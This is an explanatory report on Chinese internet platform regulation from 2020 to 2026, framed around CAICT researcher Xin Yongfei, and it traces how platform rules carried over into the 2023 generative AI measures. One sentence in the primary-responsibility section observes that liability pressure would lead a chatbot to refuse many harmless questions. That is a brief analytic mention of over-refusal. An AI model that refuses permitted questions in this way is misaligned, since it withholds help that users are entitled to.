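# Xin Yongfei's views on internet platform regulation and the platform economy

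## Xin Yongfei, CAICT and the campaign against large platforms, 2020–2022

Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) is a policy researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xin works on the development of the telecommunications and internet industries. From late 2020 to 2022, Chinese regulators fined the largest companies in those industries and ordered them to correct their practices. This rectification campaign targeted the platform economy, which consists of businesses built around online services that connect groups of users, such as buyers and sellers or riders and drivers.

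Searches in Chinese and English found no article signed by Xin, and no quoted statement by them, on the campaign, its harms, remedies or limits, or the economists who questioned its logic. Xin may well have written or spoken about it. This section therefore gives background on Xin's career, the institute they work for, the enforcement and the argument over it.

The fullest account of Xin's career is a 2017 biography, *Xin Yongfei*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Xin was then vice director of CAICT's policy and economy research department and a senior engineer. They also sat on an expert group on communications business and management under the ministry, another on internet applications, and a committee on equipment manufacturing at the China Institute of Communications. Xin had done research for the industry ministry and for the National Development and Reform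 Commission, the state planning agency. Their policy work included Made in China 2025, the plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing, and Internet Plus, the programme to bring the internet into older industries. No record of a later post was found, so Xin's rank during the campaign is uncertain. The biography mentions no antitrust work, and Xin's record of promoting industry is poor evidence of their views on fining companies.

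CAICT's ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology matter when interpreting what its staff publish. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls CAICT a key think tank under the ministry, and people move between the two. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Yu Xiaohui, a former CAICT president, as a vice-minister of the ministry, according to Sina Tech's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

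The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces China's antitrust law, brought the antitrust cases, not the ministry. But in July 2021 the ministry began its own six-month internet clean-up and ordered companies to stop blocking links to their rivals' services. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, said it would comply, according to the South China Morning Post's *Big Tech's 'walled gardens' start to crack*. A CAICT researcher who discussed platforms that autumn was therefore partly discussing their own ministry's work, which makes such commentary useful for learning how officials understood a policy but weaker evidence that the policy was sound. Any disagreement in it would probably appear as advice on implementation.

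### Why platforms grow large, and what exclusivity does

Platforms tend to grow large because of network effects, meaning that each user makes the service more valuable to others. In *中国平台反垄断政策的过去、现在与未来*, a history of Chinese platform antitrust, Ni and Ji (2021) list network effects, economies of scale and a winner-takes-all tendency among the traits that strain competition.

Suppose that shopping platform A has 1,000 buyers and 100 sellers, and that platform B has 500 buyers and 50 sellers. A has twice as many of each, but four times as many possible pairings of buyer and seller (100,000 against 25,000). A new seller who can afford to join only one platform will join A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so the gap can widen without any misconduct.

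B can still survive if sellers use both platforms. Suppose all 50 of its sellers also have shops on A, no buyer uses both services, and each buyer spends 100 yuan a year with each seller. A seller then takes in 100,000 yuan a year on A and another 50,000 on B. B can win more sellers by charging a lower commission, because joining B does not reduce their sales on A.

"Choose one of two" (二选一) is the Chinese name for a platform's demand that merchants stop selling on rival platforms. If A imposes it, each of B's sellers must close its shop on one of the two platforms. Even if A takes an 8% commission and B takes none, a seller keeps 92,000 yuan by staying with A and only 50,000 by staying with B. All 50 sellers leave B, and its buyers soon follow. Network effects made A large, but the exclusivity rule shuts B out despite its lower commission.

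### The enforcement

China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008, but by the end of October 2020 the mainland authorities had not publicly penalised any Chinese internet company under it. Many of these companies had grown through mergers that they never reported for review. Kawashima (2022) notes in *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化*, a Japanese study of the campaign, that observers had come to regard the sector as a sanctuary from antitrust enforcement.

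In December 2020 the Communist Party's Politburo, and then the annual Central Economic Work Conference, called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". "Disorderly expansion of capital" is a political slogan that the Anti-Monopoly Law does not define. It could cover unreported takeovers, subsidised price wars or a technology company's move into finance, which later made it hard to say where the campaign should stop. On 24 December SAMR announced an investigation of Alibaba, the country's largest online retail group.

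On 7 February 2021 the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission (国务院反垄断委员会, 2021) issued guidelines on how the existing law applies to platforms. They define a platform as a form of business organisation in which interdependent groups interact under rules set by a particular host and so create value together. They also distinguish the platform's operator from the merchants who trade on it, but note that an operator may sell there too, in which case it competes with merchants who are subject to its rules. Their stated principles include preventing the disorderly expansion of capital, which appears in the same passage as equal treatment of companies and support for innovation.

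Under the guidelines, regulators can generally treat exclusivity as an illegal restriction when a dominant platform enforces it with penalties, such as hiding a shop, lowering it in search results or keeping its deposit. The guidelines treat subsidies and discounts offered in return for exclusivity more leniently, since they may benefit merchants and consumers, but regulators can still act against them if they clearly restrict competition.

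The campaign had Xi Jinping's backing. On 15 March he told a high-level economic meeting that platform development had reached a "critical phase" and called for regulators to close the gaps in their rules, according to Caixin's *Xi Calls for ‘Gaps and Loopholes’ in Internet Platform Regulations to Be Closed* (2021).

SAMR announced its Alibaba decision on 10 April 2021. It found that since 2015 Alibaba had barred merchants from opening shops on competing platforms or joining their sales promotions. Alibaba had enforced this with rewards and punishments, using its data and algorithms. Merchants who disobeyed could lose promotional support or rank lower in search results. SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The law allowed a fine of between 1% and 10% of sales. SAMR also told Alibaba to overhaul its compliance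 and report on it annually for three years.

Three days later SAMR, together with the internet regulator and the tax authority, summoned 34 platform companies. Officials told them to correct their problems within set time limits and to guard against both monopoly and disorderly expansion, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulators urge platform enterprises to rectify problems* (2021). Companies that had never been under investigation now had a month to examine their own conduct. From then on the campaign included guidance of this sort as well as legal cases. The guidance is the hardest part to assess because regulators don't publish their reasoning for it.

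The cases that did follow went beyond exclusivity. In July SAMR blocked Tencent's planned merger of the game-streaming sites Huya and Douyu. In October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.44 billion yuan for making restaurants choose between platforms. Wang's *中国数字经济领域反垄断监管的理论与实践* examines disputes over merger control, exclusivity and data interoperability from what Chinese lawyers call the first year of digital antitrust. Kawashima also follows the cases that regulators brought against platforms under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Under these laws, other agencies could act against a company that had satisfied SAMR.

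### Size, conduct and barriers to entry

The closest thing to a CAICT position from these months is a September 2021 opinion article by Yu Xiaohui, the CAICT president who later joined the ministry. In *Ensuring digital economy's healthy progress*, Yu (2021) defended the campaign when it was at full strength, writing that some companies had infringed consumers' rights and disturbed the market order, and that the central government needed to tighten its supervision. This is Yu's view and does not establish Xin's.

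Complaints of that kind do not settle what makes a platform a monopoly. Peking University's National School of Development set up a task force of more than 20 people on the platform economy in June 2021. The economist Huang Yiping, who led the task force, presented its findings on 18 November, and Pekingnology published an English translation as *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*. The team wanted regulators to judge monopoly by barriers to entry rather than market share. The idea goes back to the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and other American economists developed around 1980. A company with 80% of a market cannot overcharge for long if a competitor can enter cheaply and take its customers, but a company with 40% may be able to if nobody else can enter.

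SAMR's own figures give this argument some support. Alibaba's share of service revenue among ten major retail platforms fell from 86% in 2015 to 71% in 2019, while Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace that started in 2015, grew into a serious rival. Alibaba was imposing exclusivity during these years, but the market was evidently not closed.

Pinduoduo's success does not show that the decision was wrong. It was one unusual entrant, and its success is weak evidence about how many others failed or how much faster competition would have come without the restriction. SAMR also based its finding of dominance on more than market share. It argued that entry was difficult because a new platform must pay for logistics, payment and data systems, then attract enough users on one side of the market before the other side will join. The February guidelines likewise list ease of entry alongside market share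 among the factors for judging dominance. The Peking University test was therefore closer to official practice than it first appears, and the disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give ease of entry relative to market share.

On exclusivity, the two approaches lead to much the same conclusion. In the example of platforms A and B, the rule against using both services is the barrier to entry, so someone who cares only about keeping markets open to newcomers has good reason to forbid it, even if A's size does not worry them. Chen, Chen and Yang (2024), in *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管*, start from regulatory policy and arrive at a similar rule, which is to be lenient about a platform's scale and strict about its conduct.

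The approaches differ on the "disorderly expansion of capital". If the threat of entry disciplines a large platform, the most credible entrant is often another large platform, which already has users, data and money. A short-video service that moves into shopping is expanding its capital into a new sector, and it is also the competitor the incumbent fears most. A regulator that discourages such moves in general may therefore protect incumbents from competition, even though it meant to restrain them.

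The opposite worry also has a basis. In the winter of 2020–21, the big platforms heavily subsidised community group-buying, in which neighbours order groceries together, and small shopkeepers could not match the prices. In March 2021, SAMR fined five of these businesses a total of 6.5 million yuan for improper pricing. Such entry lowers prices at first, but its lasting effect on competition depends on who is still trading when the subsidies stop. Unlike the slogan, which gives regulators no test to apply, the contestability test can cover this case, but only if they ask whether a shop that closed could cheaply reopen.

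Neither side wanted to break up the large companies. Huang wanted governance to strengthen the platforms' capacity to innovate, according to a commentary summarised in PKU BiMBA's *Boosting, not Bashing, the Platform Economy* (2022). By then the government had begun to replace the campaign with regulation under standing rules. PKU BiMBA's *Platforms* (2022) reports that Xu Jianguo, also of Peking University, and Li Huixuan of Beijing Technology and Business University reviewed the official guidelines of the preceding years and concluded that the authorities did not consider breaking up a platform feasible. The Alibaba decision is consistent with their conclusion, since the company paid a fine and gave up a practice but kept its marketplaces. The remaining question was which duties intact platforms should carry, and SAMR had already published draft guidelines on this in October 2021.

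## The move to normalized supervision and support for platforms, 2022–2026

On 29 April 2022 the Politburo called on officials to complete the rectification of the platform economy, begin normalized supervision (常态化监管), or continuous regulation under standing rules, and introduce specific measures to support platforms. Shanghai was in lockdown at the time. A contributor to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, argued that the authorities did not want to depress capital markets and the technology sector needlessly in such an uncertain economy. The contributor thought closer supervision would last, since regulators were already drafting rules that sorted platforms by scale and line of business.

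Searches again found nothing by Xin on the move to normalized supervision, support for platforms, or the enforcement of 2025 and 2026. Two of Xin's CAICT colleagues did comment on the policy.

### Campaigns and standing rules

A campaign begins when the leadership decides that a problem is urgent. SAMR did not penalise Alibaba's exclusivity rule until 2021, six years after the rule began. Under a standing rule, a regulator acts when it learns of a breach, so merchants should not have to wait for political priorities to change.

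Companies benefit from predictable regulation even if it becomes no more lenient. Suppose a platform has ten possible investments, each costing 100 million yuan and returning 120 million, and officials will eventually force it to write off two of them. If the company can't tell which two, each investment returns 96 million on average, less than its cost, so the company makes none of them. If the rules make clear in advance which two, it makes the other eight and earns a profit of 160 million.

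Wang Xianlin, an adviser to the State Council's antimonopoly commission, described the new policy in similar terms in China Services Info's *Platform firms poised to better serve real economy*. Wang took normalized supervision to mean a more predictable business environment, in which the country would avoid "sudden, intensive and special rectifications". The government could avoid such rectifications and still enforce the law strictly.

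Enforcement methods also differ, because standing rules let regulators match the tool to the problem. In *如何把握平台经济“常态化监管”的重点？*, Liu Hang and Wu Hemao recommend strict regulation to protect personal information, antitrust law to protect competition, and cooperation between regulators and platforms to make markets work efficiently. They argue for cooperation on the grounds that a platform both seeks profit and hosts a market. A platform that lets sellers cheat will lose buyers, so its interest in policing them often matches the regulator's. Their interests align less when the complaint is about the platform itself, such as its commissions, and cooperation then seems a poor substitute for binding rules.

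### Support for platforms

Officials had planned many of the standing rules before the Politburo met. In January 2022 nine agencies issued opinions on the platform economy, which ChinaTalk's *Where does China’s digital economy go from here?* summarises in English. The agencies promised to revise the Anti-Monopoly Law, write rules on pricing and unfair competition online, and clarify the limits of platforms' responsibility while giving the largest platforms more responsibility. The legislature revised the Anti-Monopoly Law that June. The pricing rules did not appear until December 2025, so for more than three years after the Politburo's announcement, companies lacked some of the rules that normalized supervision needed.

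In May 2022, China's top political advisory body pledged support for platform companies at a symposium, which many observers took as a sign that regulation was easing. In *Platforms to be under better watch* (2022), antitrust experts and people close to the regulator told China Daily that supervision would become normalized and predictable, with more effort to guide companies into compliance.

Green-light investment cases, examples of platform investment that the government publishes to show what it approves of, were one attempt to provide that guidance. He Lifeng, then head of the National Development and Reform Commission, announced them in a report to the legislature in October 2022. According to China Daily's *'Green lights' for healthy digital economy* (2022), they were also meant to show supervisors how to avoid hindering platforms' sustainable development. This suggests the planners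 thought that officials, as well as companies, were unsure where the campaign stopped. But examples are a weak form of guidance. A company planning a similar investment learns that it is probably safe, but one with an unusual idea learns little and may conclude that anything without a green light is risky. A short list of forbidden conduct would be more useful to such a company.

That December the annual Central Economic Work Conference asked platforms to lead development, create jobs and compete internationally. Within two weeks SAMR fined CNKI, the dominant database of Chinese academic papers, 87.6 million yuan for abusing its position. CNKI is much smaller than Alibaba, and the investigation had started months earlier, but the case shows that a promise of support did not stop antitrust enforcement.

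The earlier rectification took another half-year to complete. On 7 July 2023 China's financial regulators announced that they had resolved most of the prominent problems in the financial businesses of Ant Group, Tencent and other large platforms, which were now under regular supervision. TMTPost (2023) interpreted this as the end of an overhaul that had begun in November 2020. The authorities also fined Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, about 7.1 billion yuan. Although large, the fine supported Ant by replacing an open-ended risk with a known cost.

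Five days later Premier Li Qiang met with companies including Alibaba Cloud, Meituan and Douyin and urged them to contribute to growth and international competitiveness. He also asked every level of government for a "transparent, predictable, and regular regulatory framework", according to TechNode's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang acknowledges vital role of platform economics* (2023).

Official wording then became less favorable to platforms. The Communist Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 called for innovation in the platform economy and a better system of normalized supervision. That December, the Central Economic Work Conference asked officials to "strengthen supervision" and promote healthy development. The law firm Han Kun, in *坚持监管规范和促进发展并重* (2025), cites these phrases alongside the 2025 plans of Luo Wen, the head of SAMR. Luo wanted fairer platform rules, lower charges for small merchants,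 better protection for people who buy through livestreams, and algorithms that did not violate the rights of workers such as couriers. In 2022 the leadership had valued platforms for creating jobs, and by 2025 the regulator was also concerned with working conditions in those jobs.

### How CAICT's emphasis moved

Zhang Chunfei, a researcher at CAICT's Policy and Economic Research Institute, argued for supporting platforms in the winter of 2022–23. The institute's name closely matches that of Xin's department in the ITU biography, so Zhang may have been a close colleague, but Xin did not necessarily share Zhang's view.

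According to Zhang Shasha's *Central Government reiterates renewed support for platform companies* (2023), Zhang Chunfei blamed the sector's slower growth over three years on a peak in the number of people online, a weak economy, tighter government supervision and uncertainty abroad. The inclusion of supervision is notable because Zhang Chunfei was a researcher at a government institute. But the list does not show how much each cause contributed, and without that nobody can say how much growth a gentler policy would restore. In *Time to revitalize platform economy domestically and beyond* (2023), Zhang Chunfei argued that platforms should play a bigger role in the recovery now that China had relaxed its COVID-19 policy.

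In a 2021 article, by contrast, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, wrote that a handful of companies dominated the market through manipulative tactics, which wasted resources and left the government "no choice" but to tighten supervision. Yu also praised the industry for its innovation and start-ups, and noted that listed Chinese internet companies had been worth 17.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2020. Both writers thought that platforms were valuable and needed regulation, but they differed in which point they put first, and in each case the order matched government policy at the time. Both wrote for China Daily, a state newspaper aimed at foreign readers, where open disagreement with current policy would be surprising.

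In June 2026 Li Qiangzhi, deputy director of the same CAICT institute, shifted the emphasis again, to the relationship between platforms and the smaller businesses that depend on them. Discussing a new government action plan for 2026–2028 on the state television programme *News 1+1*, Li said that large platforms control access to customers and own much of the technology, while small companies supply most of the services and new ideas. Li called the relationship mutually dependent but still "rather fragile". The plan covers joint work on key technologies, including AI upgrades for industry, as well as shared rule-making and wider access to resources. On this view, support for platforms should also reach their merchants, which the 2022 slogans about growth and jobs did not guarantee.

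### Would standing rules stop the swings?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives a less reassuring account of these changes in *High Wire* (2024). She argues that China swings between lax and harsh regulation because power is concentrated among top leaders who are poorly informed. While leaders favour growth, agencies have little reason to confront successful companies, and problems accumulate. When leaders signal that they want action, officials compete to show their loyalty, and several agencies act against companies at the same time. Few subordinates want to report that enforcement has gone too far, so the leadership finds out when the economic damage becomes obvious, and then reverses course.

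Delay alone can produce such a swing. Suppose harm to merchants rises by 10 points a year, and leaders order a crackdown when reported harm reaches 30, but the reports are two years old. The crackdown starts when harm is already at 50. If enforcement then lowers harm by 20 points a year and leaders want to stop at 10, they reach their target after two years but learn of it only after four. With current information, leaders with the same aims would have started earlier and stopped sooner.

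Standing rules could shorten this delay by letting an agency act when it sees harm reach 10, without waiting for its superiors. China already had such a rule, the Anti-Monopoly Law, but regulators had not publicly enforced it against Chinese internet companies before the campaign. China lacked an agency willing to use the law without being asked by leaders.

Better data might help. In China Daily (2023), Luo Wen described plans for a national system that would use big data and AI to monitor online transactions. SAMR would learn more about the market from it, but officials would be no more willing to report bad news to their superiors. Public consultation probably helps more, since companies and merchants can object openly before a rule takes effect. Even so, the Politburo could end normalized supervision with an announcement, which is how the policy began.

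The ChinaFile contributor offers an alternative to Angela Zhang's account that doesn't require a failure of information. Even leaders with excellent information might have relaxed regulation in 2022 simply because the economy was weak and they now cared more about growth. It is hard to tell which account is right from 2022 alone. A better test is whether regulators act early and moderately without a crisis or an order from above.

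### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China’s Internet Platforms Fairer* (January 2025) described a new wave of regulatory action that emphasized rules, transparent algorithms and the balance of power between suppliers, users and platforms, whereas earlier rounds had concentrated on monopoly and expansion. The new wave included a special campaign against abuses of platform algorithms, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content, data and AI services, ran with three other agencies from November 2024 to February 2025. This campaign is hard to reconcile with Wang Xianlin's expectation that special rectifications would end, although it was far milder than the one that began in 2020.

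The new rules themselves fit the promise better. China Daily's *Smoother platform economy planned* (2025) reported that in May 2025 SAMR published a 28-article draft for public comment on what platforms may charge merchants, including commissions, membership fees and marketing costs. That December three agencies issued the long-awaited pricing rules, which experts quoted in CCPIT's *New rules aim for platforms' healthy growth* (2025) saw as a step towards more predictable regulation. The rules took effect in April 2026, according to China Daily's *E-commerce guidelines to foster orderly growth* (2026). Companies therefore had more than three months to prepare, compared with one month after the summons of April 2021.

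SAMR also drafted antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms in November 2025 and later issued a final text. The draft described risky practices that a company could check for in its own business, including exclusivity, sales below cost, demands for the lowest price on the internet, and algorithms that help competitors coordinate prices. Such guidelines create no new offences, but they help a company's lawyers object to a practice before SAMR does, which costs much less than a fine like Alibaba's.

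In January 2026 SAMR opened an investigation of Trip.com, China's largest online travel agency, for suspected abuse of a dominant position. This looks like ordinary enforcement because it targets one company under a specific law. It is weaker evidence that SAMR acts independently, since the leadership had already spent months calling for an end to "involution" (内卷), or self-defeating competition, and for better treatment of small businesses.

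The following month SAMR summoned seven platform companies and told them to restrain their promotions. Regulators had used the same tool on the 34 companies in 2021. A summons is quick, but it gives companies no decision to appeal. If regulators keep relying on summonses wherever their rules are incomplete, companies will still have to guess what officials want.

Food delivery shows how slow the alternative can be. JD.com, an online retailer, entered the business in February 2025 and challenged the market leader, Meituan, with heavy discounts, and Alibaba soon followed. Draft rules on delivery subsidies appeared only on 17 June 2026, sixteen months after JD.com's entry. Xiao Jiangping, who directs Peking University's competition law centre and appeared on *News 1+1* with Li Qiangzhi, defended the pace, arguing that regulators must follow the law and investigate thoroughly before they act.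 Xiao believes that large, long-running subsidies distort prices, turn competition into a contest of who can spend more, and put pressure on small merchants.

The case against the subsidies is reasonable, but JD.com was also the kind of entrant that the Peking University economists had hoped would restrain a dominant platform. Discounts are the obvious way for a newcomer to attract the couriers, restaurants and customers that Meituan already had, so a limit that applied equally to both would hurt the newcomer more. The draft's focus on long-running subsidies could allow a launch discount, if the final rules make clear how long a launch may last.

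## From platform responsibility to the governance of AI services

On 29 October 2021 SAMR published two draft guidelines for public comment. One sorted platforms by type and scale, and the other listed their duties, with extra ones for the largest. Chinese officials call this approach classification and grading (分类分级).

One argument for it is cost. If a yearly security audit costs 10 million yuan, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of 100 billion yuan, but half of revenue for a start-up with 20 million.

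### One platform through the 2021 grading

The *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading (Draft for Comment)*, available in English from DigiChina, sort platforms into six types by what they connect people with: goods, services, other people, information, capital or computing power. The computing type is very broad and includes phone makers, operating systems and cloud services.

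The draft also has three grades. A "super platform" must meet four conditions at once:

- at least 500 million active users in China in the previous year
- core business in at least two of the six types
- a market value of at least 1 trillion yuan, or about $156 billion according to MLex's *China's draft guidelines provide classification for online platforms, outline responsibilities* (2021)
- an exceptionally strong ability to restrict merchants' access to consumers.

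A "large platform" needs 50 million users, a value of 100 billion yuan, a prominent main business and a fairly strong ability to restrict access. The remaining grade covers small and mid-size platforms.

A company that runs a shopping site and a payment service, has 800 million users and is worth 1.2 trillion yuan would meet the first three conditions. The fourth has no numerical threshold, so officials would have to judge whether the company meets it. If merchants close their shops on a rival site when the company tells them to, as Alibaba's merchants did, that is good evidence that it does.

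If the company's share price fell by a quarter before the end of the year, it would be worth 900 billion yuan and would no longer be a super platform, although it would have the same users and the same hold over merchants. A messaging service with a billion users and only one line of business would not qualify either. Market value is easy to check, but it measures what investors expect to earn, which is only loosely related to how much harm a platform can do.

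Mok (2021), in *Guidelines for Implementing Entity Responsibilities of Internet Platforms*, lists nine areas of extra duties for the largest platforms: fair competition, equal governance, an open ecosystem, data management, internal governance, risk assessment, risk prevention, security audits and the promotion of innovation. For the shopping company, equal governance would mean holding its own goods to the same rules as its merchants' goods. An open ecosystem would mean letting its services work with those of its rivals.

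A platform's size affects these duties differently. A small platform can't shut anyone out of a market, so a duty to keep its ecosystem open would achieve little. But a small site that sells faulty chargers endangers each buyer as much as a large one does. Having fewer buyers may justify fewer audits, but not a lower safety standard.

### What became of the drafts

SAMR gave the public ten days to comment and does not appear to have finished the work. In May 2026, the database Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft on duties as "processing consultation" in its entry *Guidelines for Implementing Subject Responsibilities on Internet Platforms*. That entry may be out of date, but in *常态化监管下平台互联互通的实施路向*, published two years after the consultation, Chen Bing and Zhang Haodong (2023), legal scholars at Nankai University, were still calling for progress on classification and grading as part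 of more precise rules on making platforms work with one another.

The ideas survived in other rules. In November 2022 Beijing's Market Regulation Development Research Centre published a guide to online traders' responsibilities, with chapters on antitrust, pricing, advertising, product quality and food safety. Draft data protection rules again graded platforms by scale. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes provisions that give "major online platforms" their own duties, including storage in state-vetted data centres.

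On 7 January 2026 SAMR and the CAC released measures on the rules that online trading platforms set for their users. Cheng (2026), in *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*, reports that platforms must publish proposed rules, consult on them, allow a reasonable transition period and offer a way to appeal. They may not charge merchants unjustified fees, impose excessive penalties or unreasonably restrict how merchants run their businesses. They also may not use rules to reduce consumers' rights or escape their own responsibilities. The measures also ban a form of price discrimination in which, for example, a regular customer pays 120 yuan for a hotel room that a new customer gets for 100.

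If a platform wants to raise its commission from 5% to 8%, it now has to announce the plan and hear objections, but it can still go ahead if it can justify the fee. The procedure therefore protects merchants more from sudden increases than from high fees. It may also work poorly for merchants who depend on one platform, because they need it most but have reason to keep quiet during a consultation. Liu Jian, a SAMR antitrust official whom Cheng quotes, conceded that the complexity of platforms' business makes it hard to draw clear boundaries for their behaviour.

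### The company's duties and the state's

All these rules are based on the principle of primary responsibility (主体责任), under which a platform must itself manage certain risks arising on its service. Translators also use "entity responsibility" or "subject responsibility", which are clumsier but less likely to mislead. The principle identifies who must act and does not imply that the company bears most of the responsibility.

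Its use for online content shows how the division works. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* contrasts China with liberal democracies, which debate how to hold platforms responsible for harmful content while protecting free expression. In China the state decides what is illegal, companies must find and remove it, and regulators can punish companies that fail to do so.

This is practical because the company has the data and can act within minutes. But it also encourages companies to remove too much. Suppose a moderator is unsure about 100 posts, of which ten are illegal. Leaving an illegal post up may bring a fine, while deleting a lawful one has almost no consequences for the company, so it deletes all 100. A chatbot provider under the same pressure would make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions.

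Searches found no statement by Xin on primary responsibility, on how duties should vary with size and risk, or on governing AI services, so it is unknown whether Xin draws on the platform experience when thinking about AI. The legal texts, however, show a clear connection between platform regulation and the governance of AI services.

### What the generative AI measures borrowed

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, on 11 April 2023. In July seven departments, including the industry ministry, issued the final Interim Measures. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change as an abrupt turn towards innovation after a very restrictive draft. For example, the draft would have made providers ensure that their training data was truthful and accurate, whereas the final text calls for effective measures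 to improve it. The Interim Measures came out within days of Premier Li Qiang's conciliatory meeting with platform companies, and concern about growth may have influenced both.

Article 3 of the Interim Measures calls for classified and graded supervision of generative AI services. The 2021 drafts used the same terms, but Article 3 does not include their list of types or their thresholds. Article 16 leaves the detailed rules to government departments.

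Article 4 forbids providers from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. The 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar clause, and SAMR's antitrust compliance guidelines list data, algorithms, technology, capital and platform rules as sources of market power. Article 4 therefore probably adds little to the law, and mainly makes clear that AI companies are not exempt.

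The most direct borrowing is in Article 17, which requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to undergo a security assessment and register certain algorithms with the CAC, a process called algorithm filing. Regulators had used this category since 2018 for forums, microblogs, livestreaming and similar services. The filing system came from rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a feed.

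Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, considered this reuse a strength in his comments on the April draft in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. The CAC already had the tools, so it could write rules quickly. He also saw a drawback in China's practice of regulating one application at a time. Its rules on "deep synthesis", written mainly with deepfakes in mind, were only three months old when regulators wanted new ones for chatbots. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University noted in the same forum that the lists of banned content, the security requirements and the liability of major providers resembled earlier internet regulation.

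### One chatbot, step by step

The Interim Measures apply to a company developing a general chatbot once it offers the service to the public in mainland China, but not while it is only doing research.

The company has to test the model before launch. Three national standards on generative AI security took effect in November 2025. AI Safety in China (2025) explains that they are formally voluntary but compulsory in practice. The standards list 31 risks in five categories, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of "core socialist values". The company must filter its training data for these risks and fine-tune the model on at least 200 examples of each, or 6,200 in all.

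The final standards reduced the share of data annotation that must concern security from 30% in the drafts to 3%. Data annotation is the work of labelling examples for a model to learn from.

The company must then decide whether Article 17 applies. It almost certainly applies to a general chatbot, which can discuss the news with millions of people. It probably doesn't apply to a tool that only translates machine manuals for one factory. The chatbot's provider carries out the security assessment and files details such as its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. It also submits its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing.

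After launch, the provider must also handle complaints and label certain generated content. If it discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the material, correct the problem (for instance, by further training), and report it to the authorities.

### Hosting content and producing it

A forum does not know what its users will post, so much of its work is reactive. When someone posts a dangerous fake cure, the forum deletes the post and nobody sees it again. A chatbot provider has to change a filter or the model itself, because the model may give the same advice to the next user in different words. Article 9 of the Interim Measures reflects this difference by giving providers the responsibility of a content producer, which is stricter than that of a host.

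Blocking keywords is also less effective against a system that can express the same idea in many ways. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted in the DigiChina forum that keyword censorship would not work for generative AI. The 2025 standards kept keyword lists but combined them with tests of the model's output, which seems a sensible response to his objection.

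Testing before release suits AI services better than it suits platforms, because a developer can ask its model thousands of questions before the public does, whereas nobody can inspect posts that users have not yet written. But a test covers only a sample of possible questions, so it can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions, a test with 10,000 typical questions has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If users then ask ten million questions a day, about 100 of the answers will be dangerous.

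Monitoring and incident reporting therefore remain necessary. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into four levels. According to AI Safety in China, the level depends on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. These criteria look like a better basis for grading than the market value used in the 2021 draft, because a serious leak at a small company still counts as serious.

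CAICT (2026) itself cautioned in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that AI safety is harder to test than traditional network and data security, and that traditional management mechanisms are difficult to adapt to it. CAICT was comparing AI safety with cybersecurity rather than platform regulation, but the difficulty of testing affects any duty to assess a model before launch.

Platforms' duties towards merchants apply to AI services only in some cases. A chatbot that helps with homework has no merchants to treat fairly. But if a company runs both a travel site and a chatbot that recommends hotels, fair treatment matters again, because the company can steer users to its own bookings. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the rules on recommendation algorithms offer a precedent for forbidding such steering.

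### One model beneath many services

Counting users works badly for a company that supplies a model to other businesses. Suppose 100 apps use the same model, and each has six million users who use none of the other apps. No app comes near the 50 million users of a "large platform", and the model company has only 100 direct customers. Yet one defect in the model could affect 600 million people. A grading system for AI would have to count the people a model reaches through other companies' services.

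It is also hard to decide who should answer for the harm. The April draft made companies that offer a model through a programming interface responsible for everything the model generates. In her comments for DigiChina, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then also a member of OpenAI's board, found this appealingly simple but impractical. The supplier would be liable even for problems caused by the design of a client's app. For instance, if a tutoring company removes the filter that protects children, the supplier may have no way of knowing.

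The final text still counts companies that supply a model through such an interface as providers, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility between them and their clients. A reasonable rule would assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. The developer can test the model and correct its training, while the tutoring company knows that its users are children and can set limits for them. Both can keep records and report incidents.

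Open models, which anyone can download and run, make this division harder. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarises, Chinese legal and industry experts write that China's rules concentrate on the providers of AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. This helps small developers and universities. But if 50 companies build chatbots on a flawed open model, each has to deal with the flaw, while the developer who understands it best may have no duty to help. The experts favour more caution with the most advanced models, because someone could misuse an open one to cause extreme harm.

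One of those experts, Zhang Linghan, proposed conditions for the exemption in a 2025 essay with He Jiaxin. According to AI Safety in China, they would limit the exemption to non-profit releases whose developers publish risk assessments, disclose their data sources and fix vulnerabilities that users find. The last condition may be impossible to enforce fully, since a developer cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded.

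CAICT's public comments put more weight on developers. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that Yu of CAICT, presumably its then president Yu Xiaohui, said at one of its events in April 2026 that AI developers "bear significant responsibility" for making their technology safe. Yu also cited a CAICT finding that 15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues in mainstream language models still needed attention. It is unclear what this percentage measures, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are.

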